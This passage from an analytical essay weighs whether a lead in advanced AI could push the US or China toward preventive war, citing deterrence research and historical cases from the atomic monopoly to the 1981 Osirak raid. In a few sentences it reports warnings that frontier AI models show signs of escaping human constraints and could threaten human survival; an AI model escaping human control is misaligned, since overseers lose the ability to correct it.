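In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist disputes that AI will mainly help the side looking for submarines and launchers, as much of the fear about them assumes. Fearon cites the book for its detailed treatment of first strikes. Finding a hidden missile force requires sensor fusion, which means combining data from many different sensors into one reliable picture. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this task can be too complex for any computer, however advanced, if the information is poor enough. Defenders can make the information worse by adding decoys.

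AI could also help defenders invent better deceptions. They might use it to generate false radio traffic, plan convoys of empty trucks, or alter a launcher's heat and radar signals. The attacker would then have to sort the real signals from the fake ones, knowing that each mistake might lead to the loss of a city. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making the battlefield harder to understand and so allowing nuclear deterrence to hold.

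*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also mentions "fog-of-war machines", but as one of the weapons that could give a state a decisive advantage. They might well do so in a conventional battle, but in a nuclear confrontation they would protect the weaker side's missiles, and a weaker state could probably use them without having the world's best AI.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and several RAND colleagues (2026) recommend that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception, cyber resilience and fielding weapons in large numbers. Neither Geist's argument nor this recommendation proves that hiding will remain easier than finding. A state that relied on decoys would have to keep improving them, and it might not learn that they had stopped working until it was attacked.

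### Why quick victories are rare

Even if nuclear deterrence survived, a state might hope to gain a decisive advantage in conventional war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AGI would bring real military benefits but disputes that better and faster decisions lead to easy victories over a great power.

Intelligence helps only so much against a capable opponent. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors wins no more often than a child if the opponent chooses at random. War is more complicated, but generals can also make themselves unpredictable, and a plan that surprises the enemy usually involves serious risk. In 1940 Germany beat France by sending its main attack through the Ardennes while the Allies moved troops into the Low Countries. If the French and British generals had realised this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded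 the German army. Weisiger thinks that AGI might have found the best plan available, but that the plan would still have been a gamble.

Speed would help more, especially with large swarms of drones. But the war in Ukraine suggests that such an advantage leads opponents to develop countermeasures. Both armies there responded to drones with jamming equipment and even nets. Firepower is now so great that no system survives for long near the front, so a military that used AI would need a constant supply of replacements. Weisiger expects factory output to limit what it could do.

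He is also sceptical about cyberwar. AI might find vulnerabilities much more effectively than people do, but he says it would have no reliable way around an air gap. Russia has had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, and they have not disabled Ukrainian society.

A government that won on the battlefield would still have to get what it wanted from the defeated population. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government on either. This is a weaker reassurance than Weisiger's other points, because a state that feared subjugation would take little comfort in the possibility that its conqueror might later fail to govern it well.

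### How quickly could a lead in AI become usable power?

Fearon uses drone swarms to explain why new weapons take time to develop and deploy. AI might produce a brilliant design, but people would still have to build factories, organise production and make thousands of small decisions, many of them contested. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the weapon. He expects the largest military benefits to go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry most effectively, which depends on politics and institutions as well as on AI.

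Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years after that to integrate it. In the same volume, Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He accepts that procurement rules and caution may slow military use, but expects governments to find delay intolerable once their rivals move faster.

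A very capable AI system might also shorten some of these steps. It could design factories as well as drones, and software updates can improve existing weapons without a new factory. Getting steel, electricity and trained crews would still take time. That delay gives a rival a chance to respond, but also a reason to attack before the new weapons are ready. Slow procurement therefore makes preventive war less likely only if the rival can use the time to catch up or protect itself.

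Fearon does not think that even explosive growth would solve the leading state's problem. America's vast economic lead over North Korea does not make an invasion safe, so he does not expect that an American economy fourteen times its present size would make invading China sensible. But he accepts that an early lead in AI could help a state seize or defend territory that neither side considers vital. It could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

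### Where the race stood in late 2026

In late 2026, the best publicly released Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The leading laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, so outsiders could not measure the full gap.

It is unclear how long the American lead could last. Chinese companies have reportedly narrowed the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers this the main reason for the Chinese gains, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could slow their rivals by keeping their strongest models private, which might extend a lead of a few months.

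The United States also has far more computing power than China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and the country accounted for almost three-quarters of the worldwide build-out in May 2025. The gap is smaller when data centres of all kinds are counted. Data & Society's *Myths of AI Data Centers Arent the Future of American Prosperity* (2026) puts American capacity at nearly 54 gigawatts in 2025, or 1.6 times China's.

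Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expected the major powers to reach important AI milestones too close together for the leader to reshape the international order before its rival caught up. A gap of months fits that expectation if AI progress continues at its present pace. It would be much less reassuring during an intelligence explosion, when months could bring as much progress as years do now.

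A lead of a few months might matter most in cyber operations, where new tools can be used almost immediately. Fearon thinks that if both sides had similarly good AI, it might even slightly reduce the risk of war, because neither could be sure its own systems would work when it attacked. A one-sided lead would be more dangerous. A state that could find every intruder in its networks while disabling its rival's military communications might gain a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a time. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

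Hackers could also shorten the lead. Brundage warned in 2025 that the leading AI companies were far from ready to stop a capable state from stealing their technology. He therefore expected other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to adapt and run AI systems.

An intelligence explosion would also require AI to take over AI research. Coding agents already help build new AI systems, and they could speed up research considerably without inventing new methods. But an explosion that no longer depended on human researchers would probably require AI that could invent new methods itself, and outsiders cannot tell how close the laboratories' unreleased models are to doing that.

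### Why beliefs matter as much as facts

Leaders have to decide before they know who is right. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on their beliefs. Suppose an attack on a rival's AI programme has a 30% chance of stopping it and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. The attacker's leaders consider subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, and they think there is a 50% chance that a dominant rival would subjugate them.

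Suppose they see a 30% chance that the rival will soon reach AGI, and a 20% chance that AGI would make it dominant. The attack would then save them from subjugation less than 1% of the time, so they would do better to wait. If they raised those two estimates to 90% and 80%, the figure would be about 11%, and attacking would look better than waiting. Neither the AI programme nor the plan of attack has changed. (Leaders who considered nuclear war three times as bad as subjugation would hold back in both cases.)

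Rendall and colleagues suggest that disbelief in superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues do not consider this disbelief good overall, because it may also lead governments to underestimate the danger from AI that escapes human control.

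Leaders who doubt that AI could quickly shift the balance of power may not always doubt it. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders who had ignored the subject for years might then change their minds within weeks, before working out what they would tolerate or discussing it with the other side.

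This puts people who expect powerful AI in a difficult position. Clark asks whether they should make sure policymakers understand the technology, since leaders who believe in AGI may be more willing to attack. He says that keeping people uninformed sounds crazy, but that the case for informing them is not conclusive. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is already nervous. He admits that the American government has limited control over this, because AI companies make large claims to attract investment.

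RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a study of AGI races, notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because governments may misjudge each other's progress. She would rather see fast development, with enough openness about computing power and test results for rivals to track each other's progress. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. Kreps acknowledges that a government that revealed more about its AI during the race could be at a disadvantage if its rival kept its secrets. Openness could also convince a worried government that it really was about to lose.

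### What Washington and Beijing appear to believe

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Fearon's chapter is partly a reply to this idea. He does not think such a sudden breakthrough is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or an early attack.

It is harder to tell how many officials believe it. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026), so an official who speaks of winning the race for Super Intelligence may mean ordinary commercial AI. Participants in the policy exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting lead. They did not assume that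 either the United States or China would gain one.

Research on the subject is still limited. A report from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and says AGI's effect on US-China competition has received comparatively little rigorous attention.

There is less evidence about Beijing. If the Chinese government shared the expectation of gradual change that Mazarr reports among Chinese experts, it would have little reason to start a war over an American lead. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American company.

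Official discussion in China appears to be changing. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

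One essay does not establish what Xi Jinping or his military advisers believe, and its warning is about humans losing control of AI, not about American domination. A government that feared this loss of control might want to cooperate, because both countries would be in danger if either lost control of its systems. But it might also want to stop an American project it considered reckless, even if it did not fear what Washington would do with the results.

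## How do states choose between early war and later coercion?

A declining state has to compare a war it could fight today with demands that its rival has not yet made. The rising state's decision is easier because it usually gains by waiting. It can demand more once it is stronger, so its leaders have good reason to be patient and polite.

The declining state can't learn much from its rival's good behaviour. As Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a state that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding a preventive war than a state with modest aims. Both would try to look harmless, and the aggressive one might try harder. Limited containment, as modelled in *Hedging for Better Bets*, can force a state to give up more to keep up the pretence, but a government that expected to dominate the world could still find it worthwhile to pretend for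 a long time.

### What the declining state has to estimate

The choice between early war and later coercion depends on how much a stronger rival could extract, whether it would want to, and how long its advantage would last. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on whether the declining state could catch up, copy the new technology or find allies.

The choice depends heavily on how long the harm from a dominant rival would last. In the earlier example of a nuclear war over a province worth 1 a year, the declining state preferred war if the rival would do it more than about 0.22 of harm every later year, forever. If the harm stopped after four years because the declining state had caught up, the threshold would rise to about 0.65 a year.

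Doubt raises the threshold further. Patell and Guest observe that America's adversaries might not be certain that AI could give any country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States was on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. If Chinese leaders gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of all three at one in eight. With a four-year advantage, the harm would then have to be as bad as losing about five provinces a year before nuclear war looked better than waiting.

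But the harm may outlast the advantage. A country that has caught up can withdraw from a bad trade agreement more easily than it can restore a government that its rival has overthrown. A short-lived advantage may also make the leading state more impatient, since it has to act before its superiority fades.

Leaders have even less evidence about whether a rival would abuse its power. Patell and Guest note that a government's aims can change when new people take office, or when the same people discover how much they can get away with. Nobody has held the kind of power that superintelligence might bring, so a worried government may assume that its rival would abuse it.

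A state may also assume that a private company's lead belongs to a rival state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, although DeepMind is based in London. This is some evidence against Mueller's suggestion that Chinese leaders might discount AGI because a private company had built it.

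### What a dominant rival could demand

A state that was well ahead in AI might sell access to its best systems only to countries that accepted its terms on trade or investment. With a larger lead, it might demand territory or military concessions. For example, China could insist that the United States stop arming Taiwan, or the United States could insist that China give up its bases in the South China Sea. A dominant state could go further and order its rival to disarm, shut down its AI programme or change its government.

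Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival as a sovereign state. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but another government might believe in the danger strongly enough to risk nuclear war over it.

A working nuclear deterrent protects a state best against the demands it fears most. Other governments would probably believe a threat of nuclear retaliation from leaders who were about to lose their country, but they would not believe the same threat over tariffs or an uninhabited reef. The stronger state would therefore do best to make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Over the years, these could seriously reduce the weaker state's influence, but it could still refuse a demand that would end its independence. Trampling becomes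 realistic only if the deterrent fails or its owners expect it to.

### Does overwhelming power make threats work?

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to the military advantage that people expect from superintelligence. Researchers have tried to measure how much these weapons help a state get what it demands, and have reached sharply different conclusions.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence, however well they deter. Their fuller study, *Standoffs*, a chapter of a later book, examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Because some states acted together, these episodes include 242 pairs of challenger and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not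 have to use force.

By that standard, challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and those without them 32% of the time. Challengers succeeded 16% of the time when only they had nuclear weapons, and 33% of the time in all other cases. The gap remained after accounting for conventional strength, the importance of the issue and other factors, but it was then too uncertain to show that nuclear weapons hurt a challenger's chances, and there was no sign that they help.

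Many of the failures of nuclear coercion are well known. In 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, and did not release the crew in response to American threats. In 1982 Argentina ignored a British demand to leave the Falkland Islands. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute such failures to the nature of nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city but cannot occupy an island or rescue hostages. Any government that used one to win an ordinary dispute would also turn most of the world against it. The state making the threat rarely has its own survival at stake, so the target does not believe it would accept that backlash.

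Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects the state with the bigger arsenal to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one and is more likely to get its way. He tested this on 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win the crisis.

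Each side disputes the other's evidence. In a blog post, Kroenig (2013) called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre because some of their statistical models implied that weak states are better at coercion than strong ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. For instance, the database records the rescue of hostages in the Congo in 1964 as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States demanded nothing from the Soviets. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of Kroenig's study, found that his result did not hold when the cases were coded in other reasonable ways.

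Researchers disagree partly because they group different kinds of cases together. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so the results depend on which ones a researcher includes. A more basic problem, according to *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024), is that states with nuclear weapons rarely threatened to use them in these cases. The paper finds only ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that demanded a change, and about 30% of these worked.

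Downes and Glaser accept as successes the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. Their explanation matters for AI. A government usually knows its opponent's weapons before a quarrel begins, and it gives way early if it is not prepared to face them. Those that stay in a crisis are determined, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts who will win. Japan was different because it had entered the war without knowing that it would face atomic bombs. Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to help most when it comes as a surprise like this.

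A government that revealed a powerful AI system during a crisis might therefore gain more from it than the overall record of nuclear threats suggests. But ten cases are too few to be sure, and the threat to Japan came with the destruction of two cities in a war that Japan was already losing.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's low success rates for threats are less reassuring than they look to a state deciding whether to wait, because a strong state can still use force to get what it wants after a threat fails. Panama refused to give up its ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989, and the United States invaded and removed him. The Taliban refused to hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda in 2001 and lost Kabul within weeks. The study counts both as failed threats. However, neither Panama nor Afghanistan could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a state that can is much safer in refusing.

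### The American atomic monopoly and its aftermath, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. During those years, both superpowers faced a version of the choice between war and waiting. The Soviet Union had suddenly fallen behind and had to expect atomic threats, while the United States knew that its monopoly would end.

Stalin chose to catch up with the United States. He set up a special committee to run the Soviet bomb project on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the destruction of Hiroshima, and spies inside the American project gave his scientists a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Until it could build a bomb, the Soviet Union relied on its army, which could have overrun much of Western Europe if the Americans had attacked.

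Soviet diplomats also took care not to look frightened. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the atomic bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important.

The atomic monopoly brought the United States few visible gains after that. It did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that summer, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not yet carry atomic bombs. The city survived because the Western allies supplied it by air. The monopoly's most likely success was the Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one.

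Some people, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. In 1948 Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, described three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He mostly favoured threatening war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy, and he hoped they would give in. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a report in the Pentagon's archives, links Winston Churchill to the same reasoning. The argument was that the democracies should have stopped Hitler while he was weak, so they should now stop Stalin.

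The idea also had supporters inside the American government. In a study of post-war military planning, Gentile writes that it became widespread, but that its advocates were often cryptic because striking first offended a strong American ideal. The Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was stronger than many scholars think. Robert Jervis discusses this claim in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (2012).

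One practical obstacle to early war was that the United States could not have been sure of winning quickly. It had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself defeat the Soviet Union. The United States would then have had to fight a long war for Europe with most of its army already demobilised.

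The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That summer, the CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. An American planner who relied on that estimate and wanted to act just before the monopoly ended would have been years too late.

The loss of the American atomic monopoly made the argument for preventive war more urgent. *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, warned that within four or five years the Soviets could launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It considered four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, or rearming much faster. It recommended rearming. It argued against war partly because an atomic attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender and Soviet troops could still seize most of Europe and Asia, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

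A few officials went on arguing for war in public. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, called in a Boston speech for starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

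The United States still had a huge lead in nuclear weapons, but this did not keep China from sending hundreds of thousands of troops to fight the Americans in Korea in late 1950. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. President Eisenhower later said that his hints about using them had ended the war that year. The hints may have helped, but Stalin had died that March and his successors wanted to end the war anyway.

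Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than he publicly admitted. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets had tested a hydrogen device, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the burden of staying ready for a surprise attack indefinitely became unbearable, they would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best moment. In May 1954 he heard a military study group's proposal to consider provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, called the proposal contrary to the principles on which the nation was founded.

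That August, Eisenhower told reporters that he "wouldn't even listen to anyone seriously" who talked about preventive war. By the end of the year, official policy required the United States and its allies to reject it.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers moral aversion the most important reason for this outcome. It also credits the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. Trachtenberg's view of how strong the impulse was suggests the decision was less secure than it later appeared. The military obstacles probably mattered a great deal too, and they did not all disappear as the American arsenal grew, because by the time the United States could do far more damage, the Soviet Union had a few weapons of its own.

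Waiting also turned out better than the advocates of war had feared. Once the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, it tried to use it to coerce the West. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and he let the deadline pass. The United States resisted the coercion that Russell had expected to end in submission. The peaceful outcome was partly luck, because the crises over Berlin and Cuba could have ended in nuclear war.

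### Why a monopoly on superintelligence could be different

The American case shows that a state can hold a great military advantage, expect to lose it, and still decide not to attack. It also shows that the weaker state can hold out while it catches up. Both outcomes are relevant to AI, but each depended on conditions that might not recur.

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. A state that fell behind in AI might catch up faster, since it could steal a finished model instead of building factories to make plutonium. But a small lead in AI could compound, as Patell and Guest note, whereas having plutonium bombs did not help American scientists to design better ones. The leading state could also use its systems to sabotage its rival's programme, which the United States could not safely do to the Soviet bomb project. A monopoly on superintelligence might therefore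 last much longer than four years, or never end, and a declining state would lose its best reason to wait, which is the prospect of catching up later.

AI might also be more useful for coercion than the atomic bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are weak largely because the weapons are too destructive to use and cannot seize anything. A state with much better AI could switch off a rival's ports for a day and turn them back on, or use drones to take an island with few casualties. Other governments would find such threats easier to believe, and the attacker would suffer less from carrying them out. The poor record of nuclear coercion is therefore a weak guide to what AI could achieve in moderate disputes. It is more relevant to extreme demands on a nuclear power, where retaliation would still be likely.

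American restraint is also a single case. The officials who rejected preventive war had an army too small for the fighting that would follow, and they answered to a public that disliked striking first. Superintelligence might remove the first constraint by making a quick victory with few losses seem likely. Public opinion would not reassure Beijing much, because the Chinese government cannot know whether it would still restrain American leaders who had little to fear from retaliation. No one can infer from Truman and Eisenhower how Chinese leaders would behave with the same advantage.

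The Soviet Union's experience may be the better guide for a state that falls behind. In 1945 it had no atomic bombs, its cities were in ruins, and the United States had just used two atomic bombs in war. It could still refuse most American demands because it could do great harm in Europe. China and the United States can now threaten great harm with nuclear weapons, so either could resist a good deal of pressure from a rival with better AI, as long as its arsenal could survive an attack.

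## How often have states attacked to stop a rival's new weapon, and did it work?

When only the United States had atomic bombs, it could have attacked the Soviet Union but chose not to. Other governments have since faced smaller versions of that choice, usually when a hostile state began work on a nuclear bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to collect every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so.

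Such attacks are rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen against states without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. He also describes about ten cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but decided not to. In the 1980s, for example, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government called it off at the last minute.

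*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) found only two peacetime attacks on such facilities in seventy years. Israel carried out both, destroying a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 (BESA Center, *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, 2025).

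### What makes an attack more likely

A state rarely attacks a nuclear programme unless it has already fought the country that owns it. Israel had been at war with Iraq and Syria more than once before it attacked their nuclear programmes. It left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, although relations with Algeria were poor. Authoritarian states are also much more likely to be attacked. Britain, France, India and Australia, all democracies, built or considered building a bomb, and nobody attacked their programmes. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 journal article with the original data and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict. This confirms the calculations but not the judgements about which cases to include.

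An earlier version of the study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Yet officials often gave these reasons for holding back. Indian officials feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". The study covered serious consideration of attacks as well as actual attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Leaders who feel threatened may ask for attack plans regardless of the likely consequences, then drop the plans once they weigh those consequences.

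Sobek, Foster and Robison found that armed conflict in general becomes more likely as a state gets closer to the bomb, which is what the theory of commitment problems predicts.

### How much time the attacks bought

Fuhrmann and Kreps also examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's programme. The peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective, because the bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

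The Allied campaign against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway shows how hard it could be to stop a weapons programme by force, even with a single obvious target. Germany's nuclear programme depended on the plant. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs and set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites for weeks and still missed several, partly because it did not know they existed.

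Attacks have worked best when the target was still far from a bomb. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with little more than a research reactor may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or find that no one will sell it another reactor. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify, because the danger is still remote and may never arrive.

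### The United States and China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to test a nuclear bomb within a few years. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that President Kennedy thought such a test might be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". China would still have had far fewer weapons than the United States. The main fear was that China's neighbours might decide it was the power of the future and loosen their ties with Washington.

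Kennedy wondered aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese facilities. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, listed options including a blockade, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. He thought China might retaliate and the fighting might spread unless the Soviet Union supported the attack. American officials sounded out the Soviets several times in 1963 and 1964, and they refused each time.

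In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, became the first person outside the armed forces to examine in detail the idea of attacking China's nuclear sites. He had already concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China without risking a strike on American territory. He now estimated that an attack would delay China's bomb by perhaps four or five years. It might miss undiscovered sites, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

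On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone on China's nuclear facilities. China tested its first nuclear bomb a month later.

The test also showed that American analysts had misunderstood how China was making its bomb. They had assumed that it would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was inside a plant at Baotou. The bomb used enriched uranium instead. Baotou had no such reactor, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule, had been producing bomb-grade uranium since January. Robert Johnson had thought that saboteurs from Taiwan might be able to destroy Baotou. If they had succeeded, American officials might have believed that they had stopped the bomb when they had not. A large air attack would probably have included Lanzhou, but it would have been much more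 likely than sabotage to start a war.

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the decision largely to the presidents themselves. As Carnegie Endowment (2018) summarises her argument, Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, while Johnson was much more confident that the United States could live with a nuclear China. Her book, *All Options on the Table*, applies the same idea to North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Syria. Her account is plausible, but Kennedy had not ordered an attack either, and the two presidents faced different circumstances. Johnson was weeks from an election, was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and had access to Robert Johnson's studies, which Kennedy probably never saw.

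The disaster Kennedy feared did not happen. Burr and Richelson think the Chinese bomb may even have hastened the reconciliation between the United States and China under President Nixon.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a disputed river island in March 1969 and clashed again that summer. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but still had few ways to deliver one, so the Soviet advantage was large but likely to shrink. According to an archival text quoted in National Review, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, tried to find out how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

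These enquiries made Soviet threats believable to China's leaders. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, and by October its leaders had left the capital. Border talks began that month and the crisis ended, although a settlement took more than a decade.

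It is still unclear whether Moscow was planning an attack or only trying to frighten China into negotiating. Soviet leaders had good reasons to hesitate, since they could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon and an attack might have led to a long land war with the world's most populous country. An American official also warned a Soviet diplomat that a full-scale war could "extend into other areas of the world", as documents published by the National Security Archive show.

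The threats partly worked as coercion, because China resumed negotiations. They also gave Beijing another reason to improve relations with Washington, which was bad for Moscow. But the threats did not start that process, since the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* dates its first signs to the autumn of 1968, before the border fighting. The alert was itself dangerous, because an inexperienced nuclear force was expecting a surprise attack and could have mistaken something harmless for one.

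### Israel and Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. Israel had little to fear from Iraq's army, which was busy fighting Iran, but it expected international criticism and wanted to avoid causing a nuclear accident. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* notes that Israel justified attacking before the reactor started up by arguing that a later raid could cause a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France afterwards refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme.

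Iraq had placed the Osirak reactor under international inspection, but this did not reassure Israel. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief reports evidence that Iraq wanted to use Osirak to learn skills it could apply later if it obtained a more suitable reactor, and did not intend to produce plutonium for bombs there. So Israel was probably right to suspect Iraq's long-term aims, but wrong about how soon this reactor would have produced a bomb.

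Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the attack worked. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, yet Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work ten years later.

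Yadlin (2018) argues in *The Begin Doctrine* that, given later events, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 delayed both nuclear programmes much longer than the technical damage alone would have. Yadlin flew in the first raid and headed Israeli military intelligence during the second. He is right that neither country got a bomb. But Iraq failed largely because Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which no one planning the 1981 raid could have counted on.

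The Iraqi sources make it hard to call the Osirak raid a clear success. It destroyed a reactor that outsiders could inspect, and Iraq replaced it with a weapons programme mostly hidden from them. Iraq might have started a weapons programme even if the reactor had survived.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

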